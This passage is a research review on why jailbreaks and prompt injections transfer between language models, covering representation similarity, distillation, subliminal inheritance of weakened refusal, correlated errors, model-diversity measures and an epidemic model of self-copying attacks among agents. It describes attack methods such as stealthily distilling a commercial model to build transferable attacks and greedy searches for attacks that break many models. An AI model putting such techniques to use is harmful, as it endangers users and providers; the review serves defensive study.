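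Two models' representations cannot be compared number by number, because they may differ in length and in the meaning of each position. The researchers therefore compared which prompts each model places close together. They gave a model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its representation of each at a point four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt they then found the 100 others whose representations were nearest. If G is the set of all such neighbour links in one model and G′ the set in another, the similarity of the two models is

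m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. The measure is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour. If they agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of each prompt on average, it is 50/150, or 0.33. Two models that placed prompts at random would score about 0.005.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts whether it succeeds on another (the target). They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. The AUROC is 0.5 if strength on the source is uninformative and 1 if every prompt that worked was stronger on the source than every prompt that failed. They averaged the two directions between each pair of models, so the 380 source–target pairs give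 190 distinct values.

No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Transfer between dissimilar models ranged from weak to strong, so strong transfer did not require similarity. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-weight Llamas. That trend is therefore based on 15 pairs, several of which consist of closely related models.

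AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it breaks the target, not how often prompts transfer. It would be 1 even if only ten of the 10,329 prompts broke the target, provided those ten were the strongest on the source. Two models can therefore have a high AUROC even if one is much harder to break than the other. For an outbreak, a high value suggests that the strains strongest on one model are the most likely to cross to a similar one, but it doesn't show how often they would infect it.

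The finding also depends on which models the researchers chose. At Angell's talk, a listener pointed out that a model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such a counterexample could exist. All 20 models had already had safety training, so the sample contained no such pair. The researchers also chose to compare representations at the depth that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

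### Making two models more similar

Models from the same family are usually more similar than models from different families, but they also share training data and safety methods. Any of these could cause jailbreaks to transfer, with similarity merely accompanying it. Models can also become similar without any shared descent, by learning from overlapping text. To separate these explanations, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by distillation and measured transfer before and after. They used three pairs from different families:

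| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B |

The researchers trained each student for one pass over its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 refusals the student had written, to preserve its ability to refuse. They never sent the teacher a harmful request. An attacker could do the same with a commercial model, and a provider that looks only for harmful requests would not detect it.

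Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. Distilling Gemma into Qwen-2.5 14B raised it from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours instead of 44. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling a Llama model into a smaller Llama had almost no effect, perhaps because the two had already learned from the same data or from each other.

Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs. The researchers selected the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and measured how well they worked on the teacher. Angell described the gain for the fixed set of 10,329 prompts as "a little bit marginal", though larger for the biggest pair. The researchers then optimised new GCG strings against each student before and after distillation. The strings optimised against the distilled students always transferred better, by almost 50% in relative terms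 in one comparison and by more for the bigger models.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the student is its own control. Its base, its size and the teacher under attack stay the same, so they cannot explain the change. But distillation also changes other properties of the student, so the experiment does not completely isolate similarity.

One of these is how robust the student is. Before distillation, a well-known jailbreak called AIM, which asks the model to play an amoral character, worked very well on Qwen-2.5 7B but hardly at all on Llama-3.1 8B. After learning from Llama's harmless answers, the Qwen model largely refused it too. Such a change can raise measured transfer without creating any new shared weakness. Suppose 100 jailbreaks are strong on the student and 40 of them work on the teacher. If distillation makes the student refuse 20 of the 60 that don't work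 on the teacher, 40 of the remaining 80 transfer, and the rate rises from 40% to 50%.

The extra training could also have had an effect regardless of which model supplied the answers. Researchers could test this by training the student on a third model's answers and checking whether transfer to the original teacher rises just as much. When a listener asked whether the gain in safety came from the teacher or from fine-tuning itself, Angell replied that there was not yet enough evidence to distinguish the two.

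The first version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) stated that greater similarity "causally improves" transfer. The published version says more carefully that raising similarity "systematically increases transfer". The paper also reports that role-play jailbreaks transfer far more often than those that disguise the request in a cipher. This fits the paper's explanation, since models that represent ordinary language in similar ways may still handle ciphers differently. Gupta and colleagues provide separate support for attacks that act on a model's internal representations instead of its input. These attacks could transfer between vision-language models when the models' representations were sufficiently aligned.

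Angell and colleagues measured transfer only from student to teacher, but the direction matters for an outbreak. If agents rewrite the strain, R0 for two equally common models depends on the product of the transfer rates in both directions, so a 50% increase in one direction has the same effect as an increase of about 22% in both. They did not measure whether distillation also makes jailbreaks built on the teacher work better on the student, which would matter more for the many products that learn from a few popular commercial models.

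### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire traits that are not visible in its training data, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

A short calculation shows why a shared base would help. Let w be the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start, and let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly Jd, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. The part of this movement that points in the direction of d is proportional to

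dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, a small training step moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it is, but does not move it away. If the student has a different base, d no longer corresponds to any particular change in its weights and the argument fails. Real students see only sampled text instead of the teacher's full output, and they take many steps, so the calculation explains the tendency but not its size.

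Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much weakened refusal, a trait that matters to security, passes from teacher to student. They weakened refusal in two teachers, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by shifting the models' internal representations during each answer. They then trained students, which were new copies of the same two models, on the weakened teachers' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Control students learned from the unweakened teachers' answers to the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model complied with.

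| Strength of the shift | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Konig and colleagues divide the student's increase over its control by the teacher's increase over its normal rate. At the strongest shift, this ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61, for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all ability to refuse, while the Qwen student steadily became less safe. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' original safety training, but two models are too few to show this.

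The low figures for the control students rule out fine-tuning alone as the cause, but the cause could still be general damage from imitating a distorted teacher. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with shifts in random directions. At the strongest shift, 19% of the Llama teacher's responses to harmful requests were garbled, so the more reliable result for Llama is the ratio of 0.25 at a strength of 0.20, where only 1% were garbled.

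Each student had the same base model as its teacher, so this experiment does not test whether the effect needs a shared base. Konig and colleagues cite the original work as suggesting that the effect may fail between very different base models. Angell's student models changed after learning from teachers with other bases, but they trained on tens of thousands of ordinary answers, from which a model can learn by imitation. Someone inspecting the training data could miss the effect in both cases, because every answer was harmless.

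A student that has lost part of its ability to refuse may be easier to infect with many strains, including some that never worked on its teacher. This raises the infection probability within the student's own product, whereas an inherited jailbreak raises it between products. Both changes happen in training, so they depend on how developers build models rather than on what running agents send each other.

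### Whether further safety training breaks the inheritance

A company could try to remove inherited weaknesses by giving its product more safety training. Tan and colleagues tested several ways of doing this against their strongest attack, on products built from four base models. Without any defence, the attack worked on 75% of requests on average. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered this to 65%, and a similar method that trains the model to consider the user's intent lowered it to 60%. Circuit breaking, which trains the model to disrupt its own representations when it starts to produce harmful text, lowered it to 59%. In a separate test on all eight base models, training on human preferences after fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 67%.

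If a self-copying attack succeeded as often as these jailbreaks, and every agent that adopted it passed it on, then with five contacts per infection R0 would be 3.8 among undefended products built on the same base model. Circuit breaking would lower R0 to 2.9, so the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly.

Training a model on another model's refusals can also make it easier to jailbreak with new prompts. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to teach a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model to refuse as OpenAI's o1-mini does, using about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts. On a different set of multilingual jailbreaks, the attacks' success rate rose for all three students, by up to 16.6 percentage points.

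However, the AIM example shows that a particular weakness can disappear quickly, even without training aimed at it. Angell warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. The effect appeared with AIM, which was also the jailbreak whose success varied most between models. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the order of safety training affected the success of individual jailbreaks but hardly changed the average. These results suggest that further training can remove individual inherited jailbreaks more easily than general susceptibility. A strain already circulating might therefore fail on a retrained product, but an attacker with the base model could soon find another that works.

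In the most effective defence Tan and colleagues tested, which involves no safety training, the company secretly reorders some of the base model's internal units before fine-tuning and rescales others in ways that cancel out, so the model still gives the same output for every input. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests, and the products did their normal tasks as well as before. With five contacts per infection, that would still give an R0 of 1.3 under the same assumptions.

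The protection must arise during the fine-tuning that follows the disguise. Gupta and colleagues showed that an attack on a model's input works equally well on any model that computes the same outputs, however it represents them, so the disguised base is exactly as vulnerable as the original. Tan and colleagues attribute the protection to internal representations that no longer match those the attacker studied, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Rescaling could produce the protection because it changes how far each training step moves the model's weights, but reordering should not, because training updates a unit the same way regardless of its position.

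The defence also depends on keeping the transformation secret. When the researchers guessed it at random and built attacks on a copy they had fine-tuned with that guess, their best attempts succeeded on about 30% of requests. They acknowledge that an attacker who had the disguised model could probably work out a close approximation of the transformation, so a company that publishes its fine-tuned weights would lose the protection.

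## Common training data and correlated errors

GPT-5, Claude and Gemini share no known base model or teacher, yet readable attacks often transfer between them, perhaps because their developers trained them on much of the same material. If so, mixing models from unrelated companies protects a population of agents less than the models' separate origins suggest. But most of the evidence concerns wrong answers to exam questions, not attacks.

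### How unrelated models could acquire the same weaknesses

The most obvious source of correlated errors is web text. Every large developer collects it, so different models learn many of the same facts, misconceptions and turns of phrase. Research on image classifiers suggests how shared data could create a shared weakness. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the right label, including faint patterns that people don't notice and that a small change to the image can reverse. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites 2019 work that found different models tend to learn similar patterns of this kind. An attack that reverses such a pattern in one model can then fool other models that learned it.

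Developers also use the same public datasets to teach models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One example is Tülu 3, whose safety data includes jailbreaks collected from real use. The developers of the open model OLMo 2 1B used it, as did Chang and colleagues in their experiment with 150 small models. If such a dataset lacks examples of a particular kind of attack, every model trained on it may have the same gap.

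A third route is text written by other AI models, which developers use as training data or which ends up on the web. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrow version of this by training larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 15 language tasks. On questions that the small model got wrong but the larger model got right when trained on the true labels, the larger model got 28% wrong when trained on the small model's labels instead. On questions that the small model got right but the larger model got wrong even when trained on the true labels, training on the small model's labels led the larger model to answer 42% correctly. The larger models therefore picked up some of the smaller models' knowledge, and probably some of their mistakes.

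Finally, developers use similar training methods. They all train models to give answers that people rate highly and to follow instructions. Prompt injections exploit this ability to follow instructions.

Overlapping web text should produce shared misconceptions, which an exam can detect. A gap in a safety dataset affects what a model refuses but doesn't necessarily change its exam answers.

### Shared wrong answers

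Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both miss a multiple-choice question. They used published answers from leaderboards run by the company Hugging Face and by Stanford University (HELM). They used a regression to estimate which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement.

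| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On HELM, agreement rose much more with high accuracy than with a shared developer. Some of the agreement may come from undisclosed shared ancestry. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

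Random guessing is also a low standard of comparison. Exam writers make wrong options tempting, so two students who had never read the same book would often make the same mistake. Flawed questions also produce shared errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer to seven questions, six of which had an incorrect answer key or more than one correct option. As models improve, flawed questions probably make up a growing share of their remaining errors, which would make accurate models look more alike.

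Habits unrelated to knowledge can have a similar effect. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and followed the letters rather than the questions when Ali rotated the answer options.

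Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Their measure compares the observed agreement between two models, c_obs, with the agreement expected if their errors were independent, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90% of the time. Independent models with that accuracy would agree on about 81% of questions, so κ is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 0.47. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain the trend.

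The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that similar training methods play a part. But comparing models from different developers does not rule out distillation from a competitor's model. The measure also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, a weakness it shares with the comparison with random guessing.

High correlations in other tasks also need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, so the shared outcome can make errors correlate even when forecasts are unrelated. If outcomes are evenly split and two forecasters choose probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the variance of the outcome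 is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.0625. Their errors then correlate at 0.25/0.3125, or 0.8. Kim and colleagues' third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched jobs, has a similar problem because it subtracts the same human rating from every model's score.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring how models depart from expected base rates. Four models from competing developers departed in nearly the same directions when describing 300 writing systems. The study attributes this to the web, which it describes as essentially the only thing the models share. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists two other possible causes, training on human feedback and similar architecture, and neither study separates these explanations.

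### What predicts joint failure

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether ordinary conversation reveals which models will fail together. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how differently each pair writes by compressing the responses. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined together, the distance is

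[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 800 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.8. If they shared more phrasing or structure, they would compress to fewer bytes together, and the distance would be smaller. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the same responses with their bytes shuffled. What remains reflects the order and structure of the text, not its length or mix of characters.

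They compared this measure with the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after adjusting for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the remaining variation. With two stronger methods of comparing meaning, it weakened to −0.13 and −0.11. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for diverse writing gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups with equally accurate members.

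This study handles tempting answers better than the others because it estimates each pair's expected agreement from the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same question. But this method also removes any mistake that all the models share, so it can show which pairs are unusually alike but not how much the whole group has in common. Tieman and Markou suspect, but did not test, that similar data, architectures, training methods and perhaps distillation have left little diversity to measure.

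How often each model fails can matter more than how strongly the failures correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models from five families that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

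p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The researchers mostly read each model's judgement from its internal representations, using simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the same change lowered ρ from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

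### From exam errors to attacks

The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) extends the argument from errors to security. It warns that even "ostensibly independent models may share vulnerabilities" because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. The studies of shared errors described above do not establish this, because none of them tested an attack.

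Gorbett and colleagues' formula shows what would follow if attacks behaved like exam errors. Let p₁ and p₂ now be the success rates of the same set of attacks on two models. Dividing the joint rate by p₁ gives the transfer rate from the first model to the second. If both models have the same success rate p, this is

p + ρ(1 − p).

For attacks that rarely work on either model, the transfer rate is therefore close to ρ. A correlation of 0.26, as between model families with the first type of probe, would give a transfer rate of at least 26%. In the earlier example with five contacts per infection, that would be too high for model diversity to stop the spread. Whether diversity could stop it depends largely on whether the correlation for attacks is similar to the one for exam errors.

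There are good reasons to doubt that shared errors on exam questions predict shared vulnerability to attacks. A wrong exam answer usually means that a model lacks some knowledge or has learned a misconception, whereas jailbreaks and prompt injections do not depend on such gaps. Two models can miss the same history question because the same error is common on the web, even though their developers have trained them against different attacks. Models that know different things can also have the same gap in their safety training.

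The robustness of leading models also varies much more than their similar exam errors suggest. In the 2026 prompt-injection competition, attempts succeeded about 17 times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Claude Opus 4.5. If the same set of attacks had success rates that far apart on the two models, at most about 6% of the attacks that worked on Gemini could also work on Opus, however strongly the models' failures were correlated.

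The transfer rates that Korgul and colleagues measured on web agents imply correlations in attack success between 0.30 and 0.66 for the 15 pairs of models, with an average of about 0.46. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS, the only pair from the same developer, have about the average correlation. Separately developed models therefore tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks, at least in this test. But the cause need not be common training data. Any feature that makes an attack more effective against all the models, such as using a button instead of a link, also raises the correlation.

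To test whether the two kinds of failure are linked, researchers could give many models the same exam and the same set of attacks. They would then check whether pairs of models with more similar exam errors are also vulnerable to more of the same attacks, after controlling for accuracy, robustness and known ancestry. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar internal representations, but they did not compare exam errors. Even a clear link would not establish the cause, because similar training recipes could produce both the similar errors and the shared vulnerabilities.

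### Changing the data and keeping the rest fixed

To show that shared training data causes shared weaknesses, an experiment must change only the data. Chang and colleagues came closest to doing this. They used models from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 data collections, all with the same architecture and safety training. For each pair of models, they correlated the success rates of the jailbreak prompts, correcting for randomness in the responses.

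Models from separate training runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and models trained on different data at 0.779, so sharing data added only 0.03. Two models built from the same run, with safety training in a different order, correlated at 0.984. Repeating a run with the same starting weights and data order, which left only tiny differences in the hardware's calculations, still gave a correlation of just 0.844. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

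The choice of data affected how easily a model could be jailbroken more than it affected which jailbreaks worked. It accounted for 49% of the variation in average jailbreak success, though the 95% interval runs from 12% to 70%. In the formula above, common data would then make p similar in two models but do little to raise ρ.

That conclusion depends on how different the data collections were. They differed in source, filtering and removal of duplicates, but the experiment did not control how much they overlapped. If most of them contained much of the same web text, models trained on "different" data still shared much of it, and 0.03 is too low an estimate of the effect of overlap.

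Common safety training could explain part of the high correlation of 0.779 between models with different data. Another part comes from jailbreaks that are strong against every model. For prompts that combined a template with a harmful request, Chang and colleagues estimated the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, then subtracted both. After that, the gap in correlation between same-run and separate-run pairs on these prompts grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, separate runs on the same data then correlated at no more than about 0.48. Separating these effects helps to identify why the models' errors correlate, but a template that is strong against every model would spread just as well whatever the reason.

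The researchers also repeated the safety training of three base models with different public datasets and found almost the same gap between same-run and separate-run pairs. Both models in each pair were still trained on the same safety data, so this check does not show whether a common safety dataset makes models fail together.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of image classifier on the same 2,000 pictures. Two methods based on decision trees made very similar errors, while the errors of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were only weakly correlated with those of the other kinds. Training on the same data was therefore not enough to make the models' errors similar. Language models fine-tuned on one set of financial news had more widely correlated errors, which Li and colleagues attribute to their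 similar architecture. There was no comparison group trained on different data, so the contribution of the data is unknown.

A decisive experiment would pretrain models on datasets with a known overlap, from none to complete, and combine each level of overlap with either the same or different safety data. It would then test the models with prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, since the models in Chang and colleagues' study only answered prompts and had no tools. The main obstacle is computing time. The models in that study had at most a billion weights, and Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 processor-hours for a single pretraining run of a model with seven billion.

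## Counting effectively independent models

A population of agents may use ten products and still depend on far fewer than ten independent models, because some products share a base model or because most people use the same one or two. The effective number of models is the number of equally used, fully independent models that would be as diverse as the actual mix. Ecologists developed this kind of measure to compare communities of species, and one version gives a lower limit on R0.

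### Usage shares alone

The simplest version needs only each model's share of the population, p:

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The sum of the squares of each model's share of agents is the chance that two agents picked at random run the same model. The effective number of models is 1 divided by that sum. With ten equally used models, the sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, so the effective number is 10. If one model runs 40% of agents and nine others divide the rest equally, the sum is 0.2 and the effective number is 5.

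Squaring the shares is only one way to weight popular models. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) gives the general formula, which has a parameter q:

(p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q)).

At q = 2 this is the formula above. A higher q gives more weight to popular models. In the example with the 40% model, the result is 10 at q = 0, which counts every model equally regardless of use. The result approaches 7.3 as q approaches 1, and 2.5 as q grows without limit, when only the largest share matters.

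All these versions treat each name as an independent model. Ten identical copies of one model, sold under ten names and used equally, would still score 10. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of such measures, calls it "very crude" to treat distinct species as completely dissimilar.

### Adding similarity

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), added the similarity between species to the whole series of formulas. At q = 2 their measure is

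D = 1 / Σ pᵢ pⱼ sᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers every ordered pair of models, including each model paired with itself, and sᵢⱼ is a similarity between 0 and 1. For contagion, a natural choice of s is the infection probability between two models divided by the infection probability within a model. If a strain infects agents running its own model with probability 0.84 and agents running another with probability 0.05, s is 0.06.

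If nothing transfers between different models, D equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Any transfer lowers D. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity* states the reverse, but its own formula gives a lower result when similarity is greater. For m equally used models with the same similarity s between any two, D is m/(1 + (m − 1)s), which stays below 1/s however many models there are. With the figures above, a thousand models would count as at most 16.8 independent ones.

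Because this measure uses similarity values, it matters less whether two versions of a model count as one or two. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) points out that any division of a system into types may be somewhat artificial. If half of a model's users move to a new version that is susceptible to exactly the same strains, s between the two versions is 1 and D doesn't change.

Researchers have also measured the similarity of models in other ways, such as by how differently they write. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a standard way to turn a distance d into a similarity, e^(−ud), where u is a scaling factor that the user chooses. The result can depend heavily on u. Ten equally used models at a distance of 0.5 from each other have an effective number of 1.5 if u is 1 and 5.8 if u is 5. Infection probabilities avoid this problem because they have a fixed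 meaning, but nobody has yet measured them for a full set of models.

### A lower limit on R0

Suppose that the infection probability within every model is a, and that a strain crosses between any two models equally easily in both directions. If a randomly chosen agent becomes infected, it infects on average

c × a × Σ pᵢ pⱼ sᵢⱼ = ca/D

others. In later generations the strain becomes concentrated in the models among which it spreads best, so the long-run growth factor is at least as high:

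R0 ≥ ca/D.

R0 is the largest eigenvalue of the next-generation matrix, the table of how many agents of each model an infected agent infects. The matrix with entries ca√(pᵢpⱼ)sᵢⱼ has the same eigenvalues and is symmetric. For a symmetric matrix M, the largest eigenvalue is at least vᵀMv for any vector v of length 1. Choosing vᵢ = √pᵢ gives R0 ≥ ca/D. R0 equals ca/D when every model faces the same average risk, meaning that Σⱼ pⱼsᵢⱼ is the same for every model i.

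R0 also has an upper limit, the largest number of infections that an agent of any one model causes. This limit equals ca divided by Leinster and Cobbold's measure with q set to infinity. With c = 5 and a = 0.84, ca is 4.2. The strain can spread if D is below 4.2, and it cannot spread if the infinite-q measure is above 4.2. If D is above 4.2 and the infinite-q measure is below it, the strain may or may not spread.

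The table applies this to ten equally used products. The infection probability is 0.60 between products with a common base and 0.05 between all others.

| Ten products | D | Lower limit on R0 | R0 | Upper limit on R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 6.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Three share a base, seven are independent | 5.2 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Lineages of six, three and one | 2.6 | 1.64 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

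Counting product names gives 10 models in every row. When the products fall into lineages of six, three and one, they are equivalent to only 2.6 independent models, and a strain that would die out among ten independent products grows among them by a factor of about 1.9 per generation. An agent running one of the six related products infects an average of 1.92 agents within that lineage, so the lineage could sustain the outbreak alone.

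The value of 0.60 is an assumption. It corresponds to a transfer rate of 71%, which is higher than the roughly 32–56% that Tan and colleagues found for optimised strings between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. With a transfer rate of 44%, the middle of that range, D rises to 3.4 and R0 falls to 1.4, which is still high enough for the strain to spread.

The middle row shows how D can give false reassurance. A D below 4.2 would guarantee that the strain grows, but here R0 is above 1 even though D is 5.2. The error is larger when one model is popular. In the earlier example, where one model has 40% of agents and there is no transfer, D is 5 and ca/D is 0.84, but R0 is 1.68. Adding ninety small models would raise D to 6.1 without lowering R0.

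R0 can fall below the lower limit of ca/D when transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. In the earlier two-model example with cross terms of 0.9 and 0.1, a random infected agent infects 1.20 others on average, but R0 is only 1.02, because D depends on the average of the cross terms and R0 depends on their product. Since transfer between robust and weak models is often very uneven, ca/D is only a rough guide for real models.

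### How many attacks it takes to break a pool

D comes from averages over pairs of models, but an attacker may care more about how many different attacks it takes to break most models in use. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this. For a pool of M models and one starting input, such as a harmful request, let k be the smallest number of altered versions of that input that together break at least a chosen share of the models. Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is k/M. A low SAR means that a few attacks break many models.

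Suppose that in the ten-product example each attack works on every product in one lineage and on no others. One attack then breaks 60% of the products, two break 90% and three break all of them, so SAR is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for those three targets. If each attack worked on only one product, the values would be 0.6, 0.9 and 1. SAR is also defined as 1 when no set of attacks can reach the target. A value of 1 can therefore mean that every model needs its own attack or that some models resist every attack the researchers tried.

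Finding the smallest set of attacks is a version of the set cover problem, for which no known method is fast in all cases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the smallest set with a greedy search. Their program looks for an input that breaks as many models in the pool as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest until it reaches the target. If a joint search breaks none of the remaining models, the program attacks one of them alone.

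The greedy choice can use too many attacks. Suppose one attack breaks models 1 to 3, another breaks models 4 to 6, and a third breaks models 2 to 5. The first two would be enough for all six models. The greedy method starts with the third because it breaks the most, and then needs both of the others as well. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove that the estimate is at most

1 + (ln τ)/α

times the true minimum, where τ is the number of models to break and α is the share of the best possible coverage that each search achieves. For eight models and a perfect search, the limit is about 3.1, so an estimate of six attacks could hide a true minimum of two. Nobody can observe α for a real search. An attack that the program fails to find makes the pool look more robust than it is, and the theorem does not limit that error in practice.

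### Handwritten digits

The researchers first tested the measure on three pools of 20 classifiers that read handwritten digits. The classifiers in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second pool also differed in training data and training method, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The attacks changed each pixel by a small amount, and a classifier counted as broken if its answer changed. The most diverse pool needed the most attacks. Its advantage was clearest when each pixel could change by at most 5% of the brightness range, but it persisted with larger changes.

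They then trained 20 varied classifiers further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual classifiers hardly changed. The classifiers had therefore come to share more weaknesses, a change that could not have been detected from ordinary success rates alone.

It is less clear that the teacher caused this. The teacher was 99.5% accurate on a standard test, so most of its labels were probably correct, and all 20 classifiers also learned from the same new images. Training a second pool on those images with the correct labels would show how much of the effect comes from the teacher rather than the shared data.

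### Pools distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude

For language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared pools before and after training on the reasoning traces of a common teacher. The medium pool contains five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the large pool contains eight models from five developers. The models in both pools trained first on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and then on traces from Claude Opus. The attacks were optimised strings of up to 30 tokens added to harmful requests, and another model judged the answers. The table gives the average number of strings needed, calculated from the published SAR values over 100 requests.

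| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, all 6 models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Medium, half the models | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Large, all 8 models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Large, half the models | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

DeepSeek-R1's traces lowered the number needed for all models by 6% in the medium pool and 25% in the large one. The Claude traces then lowered it by a further 44% in the medium pool but only 6% in the large one, so the teacher with the larger effect differed between the pools.

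The paper is inconsistent about which Claude model the traces came from. The abstract, the account of the experiments and the main results refer to Claude Opus 4.6, but the introduction and the description of the pools refer to Opus 4.5. The introduction and the appendix also describe the distilled models as versions that members of the open-model community trained on traces "attributed to" Claude. The results therefore show what happened after training on traces attributed to Claude, but not what a particular Claude model passes on.

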